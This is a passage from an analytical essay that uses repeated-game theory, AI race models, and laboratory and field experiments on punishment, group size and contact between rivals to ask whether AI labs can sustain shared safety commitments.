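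(1 − a)/(a(n − 1))

The effect of group size depends on what happens to a as members join:

| Return to each member | Threshold with 4 members | Threshold with 8 members |
|---|---|---|
| a fixed at 0.4 | 0.50 | 0.21 |
| a = 2/n | 0.33 | 0.43 |

When a is fixed, each additional contributor benefits everyone without reducing what the others receive. The gain from holding back stays at 0.6, but a member that destroys cooperation loses seven other contributions in a group of eight, compared with three in a group of four. Warnings about a dangerous flaw work roughly like this, since eight labs can all act on the same warning. For this kind of sharing, a safety body should become more stable as it grows.

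When a = 2/n, as in the earlier example of a doubled pot, the group divides a fixed benefit among more members as it grows. Going from four members to eight raises the gain from holding back from 0.5 to 0.75, but raises the value of the other members' contributions only from 1.5 to 1.75. A jointly funded team of testers with time to examine a fixed number of models is closer to this case, because each new member leaves less of the team's time for the others. Dividing the benefit makes cooperation harder but doesn't rule it out, because the threshold never rises above 0.5 however large the group becomes.

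Both calculations assume that every member notices a breach immediately and responds by abandoning cooperation, even if only one member cheated. That is optimistic for a body of eight and more realistic for a smaller group, so small groups have a larger advantage than the formula suggests.

### Models of AI races

The prisoner's dilemma has become the usual way to describe the problem. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, published in July 2026, used the phrase for this reason. AI may be safer if all the labs slow down, while any lab that slows alone risks losing, but both conditions also hold in a stag hunt.

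The heads of two labs have suggested that they would slow down if their rivals did. At Davos in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. He replied, "I think so." Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but thought it "very hard to have an enforceable agreement". Neither answer committed the speaker's lab to a pause. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, quote this exchange and build a model in which either game can arise. If the risk of disaster is low compared with the profits from further development, a firm continues whatever its rival does. If the risk is high, it prefers to stop if and only if its rival stops.

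A single round can be even less favourable to safety than a prisoner's dilemma. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses a game with T = 2.4, P = 2, R = 1 and S = 0.6, so two reckless companies do better in any one round than two careful ones. But the risk of a disaster that wipes out their earnings builds up over the race. Two companies that always develop safely can expect 59 each, while two that never do can expect 68 each multiplied by the chance of avoiding disaster. Once the chance of disaster exceeds about 13%, both would be better off if both were careful, though a company that judges each release separately could miss this.

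*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) comes closest to addressing whether repeated dealings can restrain AI firms. In its model, two profit-maximising firms choose at every moment how fast to develop AI, from a full stop to full speed. Safety research advances at a steady rate, slower than full-speed development. If the leading firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

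Let h be the effective rate of disaster in an all-out race, g the speed of safety research as a fraction of the firms' top speed, α the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profits, and β the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them. For firms that start level with each other and with safety research, the results are:

- If h is below (1 − g)(α − β), they cannot sustain a permanent slowdown to the speed of safety research.
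- If h is between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, racing and keeping to that speed can both be stable.
- If h is above (1 − g)α, keeping to that speed can be stable, but unconditional racing cannot.

In a numerical example from the middle range, a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing ends up only about 1.5% worse off than if it had raced from the start. That small loss is enough to make it race, although both firms would prefer to slow down together.

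They also study the grim trigger, the threat of a permanent race if either firm cheats. If each firm sees the other's speed immediately and the risk has an upper limit, this threat sustains joint restraint whenever restraint is worth at least as much to each firm as racing (R ≥ P). The formula for delayed detection reduces to the same condition as the delay shrinks to zero, because a cheat then gains nothing before its rival responds.

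This changes if firms can see only each other's released models, because a firm that cheats can then build a lead in secret. In part of the middle range, restraint then lasts only if the delay between developing a model and releasing it is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh therefore suggest that outside evaluators working inside the labs could help.

The model implies that cooperation becomes easier as the technology becomes more dangerous. It also assumes that both labs know how dangerous the technology is. If one lab thinks the risk is high and its rival thinks it is low, the rival may race whatever the first lab does, and better monitoring would only confirm that it is racing. In that case, studying test results together might matter more than the threat of retaliation.

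More transparency does not always help, either. In *Racing to Ruin*, a firm that stops cannot restart, its rival learns of the stop only after a random delay, and each firm fears that the other may be a type that never stops. Fudenberg and Koh find that when trust is low, the firms race until disaster in every equilibrium. When trust is intermediate, they may stop at once or race until disaster. When trust is high, further increases in trust make two rational firms less likely to race endlessly.

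Faster news of a rival's stop makes it safer to stop first, because the rival will follow sooner. But it also reduces the risk of racing on until the rival is confirmed to have stopped, which can make a plan to stop together fail. In one example, each firm sees only about an 8% chance that its rival is rational, but disaster is so likely that even this chance can justify stopping. The firms can stop together if news of a stop takes longer than about 2.3 units of time to arrive on average. With faster news that plan fails, and stopping first becomes worthwhile only once the average delay is below about 0.6 units. So if a shared body improves monitoring, small improvements could, in principle, make matters worse before larger ones make them better.

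Gan's two models in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) are more useful for judging the stakes. Gan considers three labs while AI increasingly automates AI research. If the labs race, they get through this period in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that maximised their joint payoff, they would take 69 months and face a chance of about 4%. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and presents the results as illustrations, not estimates.

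If one lab adopts the slower pace alone, it achieves much less than a rule binding every lab would, because its rivals slow only part of the way. Adding labs strengthens each one's incentive to race, since each takes into account a smaller share of the danger it creates. In the model, each lab chooses a single research share for the whole period, so no lab can punish another for speeding up. The model therefore shows how much a common rule might be worth, but not whether repeated dealings could enforce one.

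*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) does model secret breaches and responses, though between two countries instead of two firms. The countries pause development while their computing power keeps growing, so each month a secret breach would bring an advantage sooner and leave the other side less time to react. In the main example, the pause remains in both countries' interest through month 18.9. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to month 31.8, and doubling it makes the pause unworkable from the start.

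The repeated game with fixed payoffs leaves this out. A promise that passes the test when two labs make it may fail two years later, even if neither lab has changed its aims. The problem is probably worse for labs than for the countries in Gan's main case, because similar rivals can overtake each other faster. When he gives the trailing country the same computing power as the leader, it catches up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

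### What the theory leaves out

Companies can misread each other. Askell and colleagues concede that their analysis treats cooperation as all or nothing, assumes that each company understands the other's actions perfectly, and ignores companies that cut corners unintentionally. A lab that promised to test a model for six weeks may think that four weeks with twice the usual staff is enough, but its rival may disagree.

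Under a grim trigger, a false alarm ends cooperation just as a real breach does, so the false alarm rate affects the condition for cooperation in the same way as the chance that the game ends. With T = 15, cooperation pays only if false alarms occur in no more than about 5% of rounds. At a rate of 4%, cooperation still pays, but a false alarm ends it after 25 rounds on average, even if nobody cheats. If each member of a group of eight sets off a false alarm in 4% of rounds, the chance of at least one false alarm per round is about 28%.

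Forgiveness reduces this problem but also weakens the deterrent. If the companies punish a breach for a limited time and then resume cooperation, at a factor of 0.9 they need two rounds of punishment to deter cheating when T = 5, and eleven when T = 15. Punishing each other for that long hurts both companies, so they will be tempted to stop early, and a company that expects this has less reason not to cheat. In this game, punishment also means releasing models without the promised tests, which harms the public too.

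Another limitation is that the same conditions usually allow many outcomes. At a factor of 0.9, the two companies can cooperate forever, but they can also cheat forever, because neither gains by keeping its promise alone. Meeting the threshold therefore makes cooperation possible but is no reason to expect it. Mutual racing also remains stable in Gan's model of two countries and in the middle range of *Cooperating against Catastrophe*.

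Meetings can help firms cooperate without persuading anyone to accept a norm. Delegates can agree on what counts as a breach, how long to punish one, and which outcome each firm should expect. If the incentives already support cooperation, this agreement might be enough.

Finally, in these models each firm is one actor with one continuation factor. A delegate may expect to work with her counterparts for another decade, but a release depends on the chief executive's patience, not hers. A lab that is nearly out of cash may place almost no value on the next round, and its rivals might learn this only when it breaks a promise it had kept for years.

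## Laboratory experiments on stable groups, talk and group size

In theory, two rivals under the same conditions can either keep their promises forever or break them forever. Experiments can show which of the two happens in practice. An experimenter pays volunteers, usually students, according to how they play a game, and can randomly decide who plays whom and for how long.

### The chance of another round

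Experimenters can set the continuation factor by ending the game at random. A 90% chance of another round gives a factor of 0.9.

*On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016) pools data from 15 papers on the prisoner's dilemma, in which 2,415 people made 157,170 choices. Each pair of players stayed together until their game ended, and then each player began a new game. The table gives the survey's estimates of how many players cooperate in the first round of a game, for one set of payoffs.

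| Game | 10.5% chance of another round | 50% chance | 89.5% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 49% | 55% | 62% |
| Seventh | 30% | 49% | 69% |
| Fifteenth | 20% | 50% | 81% |

Raising the chance of another round from the lowest level to the highest increases cooperation by only about 14 percentage points in a player's first game, but by 61 points in the fifteenth. People apparently have to learn from experience that a long relationship is worth protecting. The leaders of AI companies are still in their first game of this kind and will probably not play fifteen, so the smaller effect may be the better guide to their behaviour.

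The survey also tests the theoretical threshold, (T − R)/(T − P). In the seventh game, 49% of players cooperated in the first round when the chance of another round was above the threshold, compared with 14% when it was below. So the threshold matters, but about half of the players cheated even when cooperating could have earned them more. Dal Bó and Fréchette conclude that the evidence contradicts a common assumption in research on how firms keep prices high without an explicit agreement: that the firms will settle on the outcome that is best for all of them.

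Cooperation depended heavily on how much trust it required. In one experiment, cooperating was worthwhile if a player saw at least about a 5% chance that the other was cooperative, and 86% of players cooperated in the first round of the seventh game. In another, the required chance was 80%, and very few players cooperated. Both experiments were above the theoretical threshold for cooperation.

Dal Bó and Fréchette use a stricter test, which asks whether cooperation pays against a rival who is equally likely to be cooperative or a cheat. In terms of the four payoffs, the chance of another round must then be at least

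(T − R + P − S)/(T − S)

This version includes S, the sucker's payoff, which raises the threshold in the earlier example of two AI companies from 0.5 to 0.6 at modest stakes and from about 0.86 to 0.92 at high stakes. A continuation factor of 0.9 therefore exceeds both thresholds at modest stakes, but only the lower one at high stakes.

That difference matters because people who passed only the weaker test cooperated about as rarely as people who played a single round. If companies behave like these players, two labs that would lose a great deal by being left behind would mostly race, even though in theory they could sustain restraint. Reducing what a lab loses when its rival cheats might then help more than lengthening the relationship. Passing the stricter test did not guarantee cooperation. By the fifteenth game, 63% of players who passed it cooperated in the first round, compared with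 20% of those who failed it.

### When the last round is known

In theory, players who know which round is the last should not cooperate in any round. Dal Bó's *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future* compared games that ended at random with games that had a fixed number of rounds and the same expected length. Players cooperated significantly more when the ending was random. They also cooperated about four times as much when there was a 75% chance of another round as when the game was played only once.

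A public goods experiment by Lugovskyy and colleagues complicates this. According to the survey, players did not contribute more on average when the ending was random, but their contributions fell more sharply between the first and last rounds when they knew which round was the last. Dal Bó and Fréchette describe a collapse at the end as a hallmark of games with a known length.

So people often cooperate for a while and then stop, rather than reasoning all the way back from the last round as the theory assumes they do. Labs that expect one model to settle the race might therefore keep their promises until shortly before they build it. Several years of good conduct would then be weak evidence of what they would do with that model.

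### Fixed partners and changing strangers

A different set of experiments tests stable membership more directly. Andreoni (1988), in *Why Free Ride?*, had 70 people play ten rounds of a public goods game in groups of five. Each player received 50 tokens per round. Each token she kept earned her one cent, and each token she put into the common pot earned every member of the group, including her, half a cent. Thirty players, called partners, stayed in the same group throughout. The other forty, called strangers, joined a new, randomly chosen group after every round.

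Partners gave less than strangers in every round, even though they had more reason to cooperate. On average, partners gave 16.6 tokens and strangers 20.7. In the last round, 70% of partners gave nothing, compared with 42.5% of strangers. But the thirty partners made up only six groups, so one or two unusually selfish groups could have lowered their average a good deal.

Andreoni then surprised half of the players by announcing that the game would start again. The partners went back to giving almost exactly what they had given in the first round. The strangers' average rose from 9.9 tokens to 14.5, but fell to 5.3 two rounds later. A fixed group therefore seems able to treat a restart as a chance to try again. A safety body whose members had slipped into half-hearted reporting might benefit from a formal relaunch, but the restarted game ran for only three rounds, too few to tell whether the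 improvement would last.

Rachel Croson repeated the experiment with groups of four in *Partners and strangers revisited* (1996) and found the opposite. Partners gave significantly more than strangers, and the restart had a larger effect on partners. She read her results as compatible with strategic play, in which a player gives early in the hope that others will respond.

Later experiments had mixed results. *Partners versus Strangers* (Andreoni and Croson, 2008) reviewed 13 comparisons, including the authors' own, between people who stayed in the same group ("partners") and people who were regrouped each round ("strangers"). Partners gave more in five, strangers gave more in four, and four found no difference. The experiments differed in payoffs and procedures, so this count is only a rough summary, but it gives little support to the idea that keeping a group together is enough to make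 its members generous.

One explanation is that many players do not fully understand the game. The review describes a 1995 experiment in which Andreoni paid players according to their rank, so a player who helped the others could only hurt herself. Some still contributed. From this he estimated that confusion accounted for at least a third of all cooperation in the ordinary game, and that a real preference for cooperating accounted for at least 43%. Many players understood well before they stopped contributing that giving nothing would earn them the most. They first tried to get the others to cooperate, and gave up when that failed.

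Another possible explanation is that stable membership mainly makes people more predictable, in which case small experiments could easily find higher average giving among either partners or strangers. Thomas Palfrey and Jeffrey Prisbrey estimated how much satisfaction players got from giving and found no difference between the two groups, but the strangers behaved more erratically. Predictability might still be useful to AI developers, since a lab that can forecast what a rival will do has less need to prepare for the worst.

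The players also had little practice. Andreoni and Croson note that people learn the value of a good reputation only after playing several repeated games, and most of these players had played only one. In the prisoner's dilemma, too, the prospect of future dealings had little effect on beginners.

### Adding the power to punish

The results change considerably when players can punish each other. For *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, Fehr and Gächter (1999) recruited 112 students to play a game in groups of four. Each player received 20 tokens a round, and each token contributed to the pot returned 0.4 tokens to every member. Everyone played ten rounds with punishment and ten without, and the order varied between sessions.

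In the rounds with punishment, players saw each member's contribution and could then pay to reduce a particular member's earnings. Each punishment point removed 10% of the target's earnings for that round. One point cost the punisher one token, and ten points cost thirty. The table shows the average contribution out of 20 tokens.

| Groups | Rounds | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
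| Change every round | All ten | 3.7 | 11.5 |
| Change every round | Last | 1.9 | 12.3 |
| Fixed | All ten | 7.5 | 17.0 |
| Fixed | Last | 3.2 | 18.2 |

Members of fixed groups contributed 3.8 tokens more per round than members of changing groups without punishment, and 5.5 more with it. More importantly, contributions fell towards zero even in the fixed groups without punishment, but rose towards the maximum when punishment was allowed. In the last round with punishment, 82.5% of fixed-group members contributed all 20 tokens. The changing groups also gave much more with punishment, but they never settled on a common standard, and their members' contributions in the last round ranged from very little to the full amount.

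Players punished someone more the further that person's contribution fell short. In the fixed groups, a member who gave at least 14 tokens less than the others' average received 6.8 punishment points on average and lost about two-thirds of that round's earnings. Fehr and Gächter also shuffled the order in which contributions appeared, so that nobody could track an individual from one round to the next. Members of a fixed group could therefore learn what to expect from the group as a whole but not which individuals to trust.

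Players in this experiment could punish one person and spare the rest, whereas a lab that stops sharing warnings in protest punishes every other member. A shared safety body would need a similar way to punish one member alone, such as a rule that cuts off that member's access to the others' warnings. Members would also need to see what each of them had contributed, which is much harder when the contribution is a confidential test result.

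Players punished others even when they would never knowingly meet them again, so they could not have been doing it to get better treatment later. Fehr and Gächter attribute this to anger at people who take advantage of others. It's less clear that a company would act on anger. A researcher might be furious that a rival hid a dangerous flaw, but her chief executive would probably ask what the company gains by starting a dispute.

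In *Monetary and Non-Monetary Punishment in the Voluntary Contributions Mechanism*, Masclet, Noussair and colleagues (2001) replicated the finding that punishment sharply increases contributions. But both experiments protected punishers from revenge. When Nikiforakis let punished players strike back, contributions declined at about the same rate as in games with no punishment, whether or not the groups were fixed. Large AI developers have many ways to strike back, such as withholding their own warnings or hiring away a critic's staff, so this result may apply to them better than the earlier findings. An independent body that imposed the penalties could make revenge less likely, since no single rival would be responsible for them.

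### Group size and new members

Cooperation can fail even when nobody gains by cheating. Roberto Weber studied this in the minimum-effort game, where each player chooses a number from 1 to 7 and earnings depend on the player's own choice and the lowest choice in the group. Each player earns 90 cents if everyone chooses 7 and 30 cents if everyone chooses 1, but a player who chooses 7 loses 30 cents if anyone else chooses 1.

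The game is a stag hunt with seven options instead of two, so the only reason to choose a low number is fear that someone else will. Labs that cut corners only because they fear being left behind are in much the same position. The game also fits risks that depend on the least careful developer, since one lab's release of a dangerous model can cause harm however careful the others are.

Group size has a very large effect on coordination. *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups* (Weber, 2006) collects results from earlier experiments. By the fifth round, everyone was choosing 7 in 86% of the 37 pairs, 18% of the 27 groups of three, and none of the groups of six or more. In all 14 groups of eight or more, at least one player had chosen 1.

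When cooperation fails if even one member loses confidence and backs out, each added member makes failure more likely. The best size for a safety body may therefore depend on its task. A body that circulates warnings could be large, since each extra warning helps everyone, while an agreement to delay releases might work better with two or three labs.

Weber then tried to build large groups that could cooperate. Five groups started with 12 students, and the lowest choice fell to 1 in all five. Twelve other groups started with two students and grew to 12, usually by one person at a time. In nine of them, the newcomers had seen the lowest choice in every earlier round, and everyone knew that they had. In the other three, the newcomers had waited in another room and knew nothing of the group's past.

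All three groups with uninformed newcomers had fallen to 1 by the time they had eight members. Of the nine groups with informed newcomers, three still had everyone choosing 7 when they first reached 12 members, three had a lowest choice between 3 and 5, and three had fallen to 1. Growing slowly with informed newcomers therefore helped but often failed. Nine groups is a small sample, and when Weber compared whole groups, the difference between these and the groups that had started large was only marginally significant.

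Groups also learned from growing. Members of one group came to expect the lowest choice to fall by one whenever somebody joined, so they lowered their own choices in advance and caused the drop they expected. In a related experiment, Weber let four students decide how quickly their groups should grow. All four expanded too fast at first, and cooperation dropped. Two started again more slowly and reached 12 members with high choices.

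An AI lab in a race can gain by cheating, so the public goods game is a harder and more relevant test. In *Growing Groups, Cooperation, and the Rate of Entry*, Ranehill, Schneider and Weber (2014) divided 252 students into sets of six. After one round together, the two students in each set who had given most formed a small group, and the other four formed a larger one. Over the next ten rounds, the small groups gave an average of 15.9 tokens out of 20, and the larger ones 5.4. Ranehill and colleagues sorted the students this way to create the problem a cooperative club faces when it admits members with worse habits.

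In the fast version, all four outsiders joined the small group at once, while in the slow version one joined every second round. Over the first six rounds after the slow groups were complete, members gave an average of 9.7 tokens in the slow groups and 5.7 in the fast ones. This difference of about 70% was only marginally significant (p = 0.07), with 14 groups of each kind. Slow growth delayed the decline in giving but didn't stop it, and in the last ten rounds the averages fell to 6.7 and 3.4.

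Much of the difference among the original members appeared before anyone had joined. Those who learned that four outsiders would arrive together cut their contributions to about 10 tokens, while those who expected one newcomer at a time kept giving more than 15. The announcement of a rapid expansion alone apparently made members expect less of each other.

In a third version, members voted on how many outsiders to admit. These groups kept cooperation high but stopped growing too early, even though the experimenters had set the payoffs so that a larger group could earn more. Recently admitted members opposed further growth most strongly.

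These results support starting a new AI body, such as the planned standards authority, with its few founders, adding firms gradually, and showing each newcomer what the members have done so far. Showing this may be difficult, because a body that keeps its members' conduct confidential has no good record to show. An agreement that many companies sign on the same day, like the Paris call, has neither advantage.

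### Talk, sellers and teams

The players in these public goods and minimum-effort experiments could not talk to each other, whereas delegates to a shared safety body meet mainly to talk.

Experimenters generally find that people cooperate more in a prisoner's dilemma played once if they talk first, and that talking face to face helps more than written messages. Talk should make no difference between players who care only about money, but many players want to cooperate if others will, so for them a believable promise removes the main obstacle. The advantage of talking face to face is one reason to prefer regular meetings to a shared mailing list.

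Talk is less reliable as a way to coordinate larger groups. Weber cites an experiment by Gary Charness in which talk helped small groups coordinate, but adds that in other experiments large groups found coordination difficult even when they could communicate. A player in a group of 12 may believe most of the promises she hears but doubt one of them, and in a minimum-effort game that doubt is enough to make her choose a low number.

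Economists also ask students to play competing sellers, which is closer to the commercial setting of AI developers. Cooperation then means keeping prices high at the customers' expense. Two sellers sometimes do this without talking, but four or more seldom do unless they can talk. Talking can therefore help players cooperate even when their task is to compete. But sellers who agree to a high price expect to profit within a round or two, whereas a developer that delays a model to make it safer may never recover the lost revenue, because much of the benefit goes to the public.

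In most of these experiments, each player also decides only for herself. Social psychologists have found that groups tend to compete more with other groups than individuals do with each other. This is probably because group members can give each other arguments for distrusting the other side, they can present a selfish choice as loyalty to their colleagues, and no single member has to take the blame for it.

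Two researchers who meet every month as delegates are much like two individuals in an experiment, but a group decides whether to release a model. A delegate might become more willing to cooperate through these meetings even as internal meetings make her company less willing.

A delegate may also find it harder to compromise on her lab's behalf than on her own. A player in an experiment who trusts someone who then cheats loses her own money, whereas if a delegate persuades her lab to wait and the rival does not, her colleagues lose customers because of her advice. She therefore has a reason to be more suspicious in her official role than in private, even of a counterpart she likes.

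### From students to companies

The sums in these experiments were small. In Andreoni's game, a player could gain at most 25 cents a round by keeping all of her tokens. Fehr and Gächter's students earned about $34 each for two hours, including a fee for turning up. People who give up a few cents to help their group may not give up their company's lead, so the size of an effect in the laboratory is weak evidence of its size among AI developers.

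The direction of an effect is more useful. If students with nothing else at stake stop cooperating once they can take revenge on each other, or once four newcomers arrive at once, companies under commercial pressure have no obvious reason to do better. Failures in easy conditions are in this respect more informative than successes. But the argument has limits, since companies have lawyers, written agreements and public reputations, which students in an experiment lack.

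When Fehr and Gächter introduced punishment halfway through a session, the same people immediately contributed more, and when they removed it, contributions immediately fell. Selection therefore cannot explain the effect of punishment.

The experiments are much weaker evidence about socialisation. Partners in a public goods game stay in the same group, but they never learn who the others are. Fehr and Gächter sent invitations to students' private addresses to reduce the chance that any of them knew each other. Such a game can test the effect of repeated dealings, but not of friendship, professional respect or three years of argument. Delegates from AI companies often know each other well and may have worked together before. A null result for anonymous partners therefore does not show that stable membership is useless in a real committee.

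The players also knew exactly what each choice would pay and learned at least the total contribution after every round. AI developers often lack both kinds of information, which probably makes cooperation harder for them than for the students.

A more relevant experiment would use teams that each sent a delegate to talk with the other team's delegate over several weeks, while a leader who never attended the talks made the final choice and kept most of the money. Experimenters could randomly vary how long the same delegates served and whether the leaders ever met. The most useful measurement would be how often a leader broke a promise that both delegates had sincerely made.

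## Field experiments on contact between rivals

Field experiments assign participants at random, as laboratory experiments do, but the participants are real business owners or neighbours who get to know each other. The one most relevant to AI companies took place in Nanchang, in south-eastern China.

### A year of monthly meetings

For *Interfirm Relationships and Business Performance*, Cai and Szeidl (2018) worked with a city agency that invited firms less than about three years old to join business associations. Around 5,400 expressed interest. The researchers randomly selected 2,820, put 1,500 of them into groups of about ten, and told the other 1,320 there was no room. The firms averaged 36 employees and included textile makers, restaurants and wholesalers. Nearly all were run by their owners.

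The groups met every month for a year. Managers usually took turns hosting. The host would show the others around the firm, and then they would all talk for hours about borrowing, hiring, suppliers and customers. Attendance averaged 87%. The agency offered a certificate to managers who came to at least ten of the twelve meetings and answered the surveys, but managers outside the groups could earn the same certificate just by answering the surveys.

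By the end of that year, revenue had grown 8.1% more in the firms that met than in those that didn't. A year after the meetings ended, the gap was 10.3%. Profits also rose, and the firms that met gained about 9% more clients and suppliers than the others and scored higher on a survey of management practices. If a firm's peers were 10% larger, its sales rose by about a further 1%.

Selection cannot explain these gaps, because the firms that met were chosen at random. But every firm in the study had volunteered, so the trial can't show what meetings would do for a company that doesn't want to attend. This limit matters less because AI companies that join a shared safety body are volunteers too.

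Regular meetings between firms could also help them fix prices. Cai and Szeidl think price fixing is unlikely to explain their results, because the firms were small players in a large market and the ones that met hired more people and bought more materials. Firms that collude usually sell less at a higher price. Collusion would be harder to rule out among a few AI companies that dominate their market.

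### Regular groups and one-off meetings

The researchers also invited 466 managers from the regular groups to a single meeting with about ten managers from other groups. They could then compare how the same manager treated people he had met every month and people he had met once.

During the year of the meetings, a manager received referrals, such as introductions to clients or new employees, from an average of 2.2 more people in his regular group than in his one-off group, and did business directly with 1.2 more. Both differences grew slightly the following year.

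To measure trust, Cai and Szeidl asked each manager to imagine having RMB 100,000. He could give any part of it to another manager, whose project would triple the money and who could then return any amount. Managers said they would give about four times as much to a member of their regular group as to someone from the one-off meeting. The gap was still there a year after the meetings ended.

This is good evidence that repeated contact builds trust between business owners, though the trust question involved no real money. It's weaker evidence that stable membership matters, because the regular groups met twelve times and the others once. The comparison can't separate the effect of seeing the same people from that of spending more time in meetings. A better test would have all managers attend twelve meetings, some with the same group throughout and others with a different group each time.

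In the year after the programme ended, 57% of the managers still met at least one member of their group about once a month, even though they were no longer offered a certificate. The lasting effects may therefore depend partly on meetings that the managers arranged themselves.

Most of these new relationships were between firms that could profit from each other, such as a supplier and its client. The trust question was about a randomly chosen member of the group, who may not have been a competitor. So the trial shows that managers came to trust the people they met, but not how much they came to trust their rivals.

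### What managers told their competitors

Another part of the trial tested what managers would do for a rival. Halfway through the year, the researchers phoned and texted randomly chosen managers about two little-known financial products. One was a government grant of up to RMB 200,000 (about $32,000), which could strengthen a competitor's business. The other was a personal savings product that paid almost 7% a year, when similar products paid 4% or 5%. It would make a competitor slightly richer but wouldn't help the competitor's firm.

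In some groups nobody received the tip, while in others half or 80% of the members did. Cai and Szeidl compared how many of the managers who had not received it applied in each kind of group. They also split the groups by how many competitors the average member had within the group. The table shows how much applications rose, in percentage points, when at least one other member had received the tip.

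| Tip | Groups with fewer competitors | Groups with more competitors |
|---|---|---|
| Grant for the firm | 41 | 20 |
| Savings product for the manager | 34 | 36 |

Competition roughly halved the spread of the tip about the grant but did not affect the spread of the tip about savings. Managers in the more competitive groups seem to have talked just as much but kept quiet about what could help a rival, since talking less would have reduced the spread of the savings tip too.

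The researchers measured competition by asking managers, after the meetings, which members they competed with. They did not assign the level of competition, and relied on the random make-up of the groups to make the comparison fair. But they also cite an independent experiment in Ghana, in which Hardy and McCasland deliberately varied the level of competition and found that a new weaving technique spread less where competition was stronger.

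The stakes were fairly low. Of the 676 firms in the study that applied for the grant, 51 won it. An application was therefore worth at most about RMB 15,000 on average, or about 2% of a typical firm's annual profit. If competition halves the sharing of a tip worth that little, it could reduce sharing much more when the information affects which lab has the best model.

However, the tip did spread in the competitive groups. A rise of 20 points is substantial, and Cai and Szeidl take this to mean that firms gained more from sharing than what they lost by helping competitors. They also found no significant evidence that firms gained less from the meetings when their group contained more competitors, possibly because similar firms give better advice, which may make up for what they hold back.

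This worry is a little surprising, since the firms were small and the market was large. The researchers suggest that a competitor who knew a firm's operations could use the grant to offer that firm's clients lower prices. If so, closer contact can make sharing more dangerous, because a manager who has toured a firm's factory knows better how to compete with it. The researchers also suggest that managers may just feel cautious about helping a competitor, even when they can't identify a likely loss.

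A warning that criminals have found a way to trick every company's chatbot is like the savings tip, because a rival that acts on it gains no advantage over the sender. A detailed account of how a model acquired a dangerous capability is more like the grant tip, because it may also help a rival build a better model. Members of the Frontier Model Forum have agreed to share both kinds of information, but the results from Nanchang suggest that they will be more forthcoming about outside threats. A large number of shared warnings would therefore be weak evidence that members also share information that could help a rival compete.

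Secrecy may also do more damage in AI. In any group that had the tip, at least half of the managers had received it, so if one kept quiet, another could still mention it. But a lab that finds a flaw in its own model may be the only one that knows about it.

### Team-mates and opponents

The managers in Nanchang competed in the market but not in the meetings. A cricket experiment in India compared cooperation and competition more directly. Matt Lowe's *Types of Contact* (2021), as summarised in VoxDev's *Can contact between groups reduce prejudice?*, randomly assigned men from different castes to cricket teams or to a control group. Contact as team-mates led to more friendships between castes and more efficient trade, while contact as opponents reduced both.

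Researchers at two AI companies can be team-mates and opponents in the same week, if they design a test for dangerous biological capabilities together while their employers launch competing products. The cricket results suggest that working together should build trust and competing should damage it. They can't show which effect is stronger, because a cricketer doesn't have to play with and against the same person at once. The more competitive groups in Nanchang are closer to the AI companies' situation. Managers there shared information freely unless it could help a rival's firm, in which case they held some of it back.

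The cricket study also suggests that a safety body's tasks may matter as much as how often it meets. Engineers from several labs who must produce a joint test share a goal. If each lab instead presents its own safety results for comparison, the meeting may feel more like a competition. Such comparisons might still be useful because they can reveal a broken promise, but they are less likely to build trust between participants.

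### When behaviour changes only inside the group

Even contact between team-mates may have narrow effects. In *Building social cohesion between Christians and Muslims through soccer in post-ISIS Iraq*, Mousa (2020) randomly assigned Christians displaced by the Islamic State to all-Christian football teams or to teams that also included Muslims. J-PAL, a research centre that promotes randomised trials, reports in its summary, *Inter-religious Soccer Leagues to Promote Social Cohesion in Post-ISIS Iraq*, that the study covered 459 Christian and 70 Muslim players in 42 teams.

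Christians with Muslim team-mates were more likely to vote for a Muslim from another team to receive a sportsmanship award. They were also more likely to register for a mixed team the next season and to train with Muslims six months after the experiment. *Creating Coexistence* (Mousa 2019), an earlier draft, reported increases of 16, 12 and 34 percentage points respectively, though the increase in registration was only marginally significant.

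The effects largely did not extend beyond the league. Playing on a mixed team made no substantial difference to whether Christians ate at a restaurant in Mosul, a mostly Muslim city, or attended a mixed social event. The result for the social event is less certain, because a still earlier draft reported a large effect. *Overcoming the Trust Deficit* (Mousa 2018) found that players from mixed teams were 26 points more likely to attend one. This change between drafts shows that early results from a new programme can change a good deal. The study continued into 2019, so the first draft probably covered only some of the eventual data.

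For AI companies, the working group is the equivalent of the league. Delegates who have learned to be candid there may be just as candid with a newcomer from another lab, much as the Christian players' better treatment of Muslims extended to those on other teams. That doesn't mean they will be candid when their companies bid for the same customer or when a journalist asks about a rival's safety record.

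A 2024 experiment in India by Chakraborty, Ghosh, Lowe and Nellis suggests that stable groups also involve a trade-off. It compared broad contact (meeting many members of another group) with deep contact (spending longer with one member). VoxDev reports that deep contact built social and economic ties, while broad contact corrected mistaken beliefs about the other group. Neither effect extended fully to the rest of that group. A safety body that keeps the same delegates for years may therefore build strong ties between them, while one that rotates them might give each company a more accurate picture of its rivals.

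### The wider record on contact

These sports experiments test the contact hypothesis, the idea that contact between groups reduces prejudice. Gordon Allport set it out in *The Nature of Prejudice* in 1954. He thought contact worked best when the groups had equal status, common goals, cooperation and the support of authorities. Companies in a safety body can share goals and cooperate on its work, but they do both much less in the market.

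Pettigrew and Tropp (2006) combined 515 studies of more than 250,000 people in 38 countries and concluded that contact reduces prejudice, even when Allport's conditions are missing. But only a small fraction of the studies assigned people at random. In the others, less prejudiced people may have been more willing to mix, and safety bodies have the same selection problem. Lowe (2024), in *Has intergroup contact delivered*, makes a similar criticism but adds that Pettigrew and Tropp present some evidence of consistent benefits in the better-designed studies.

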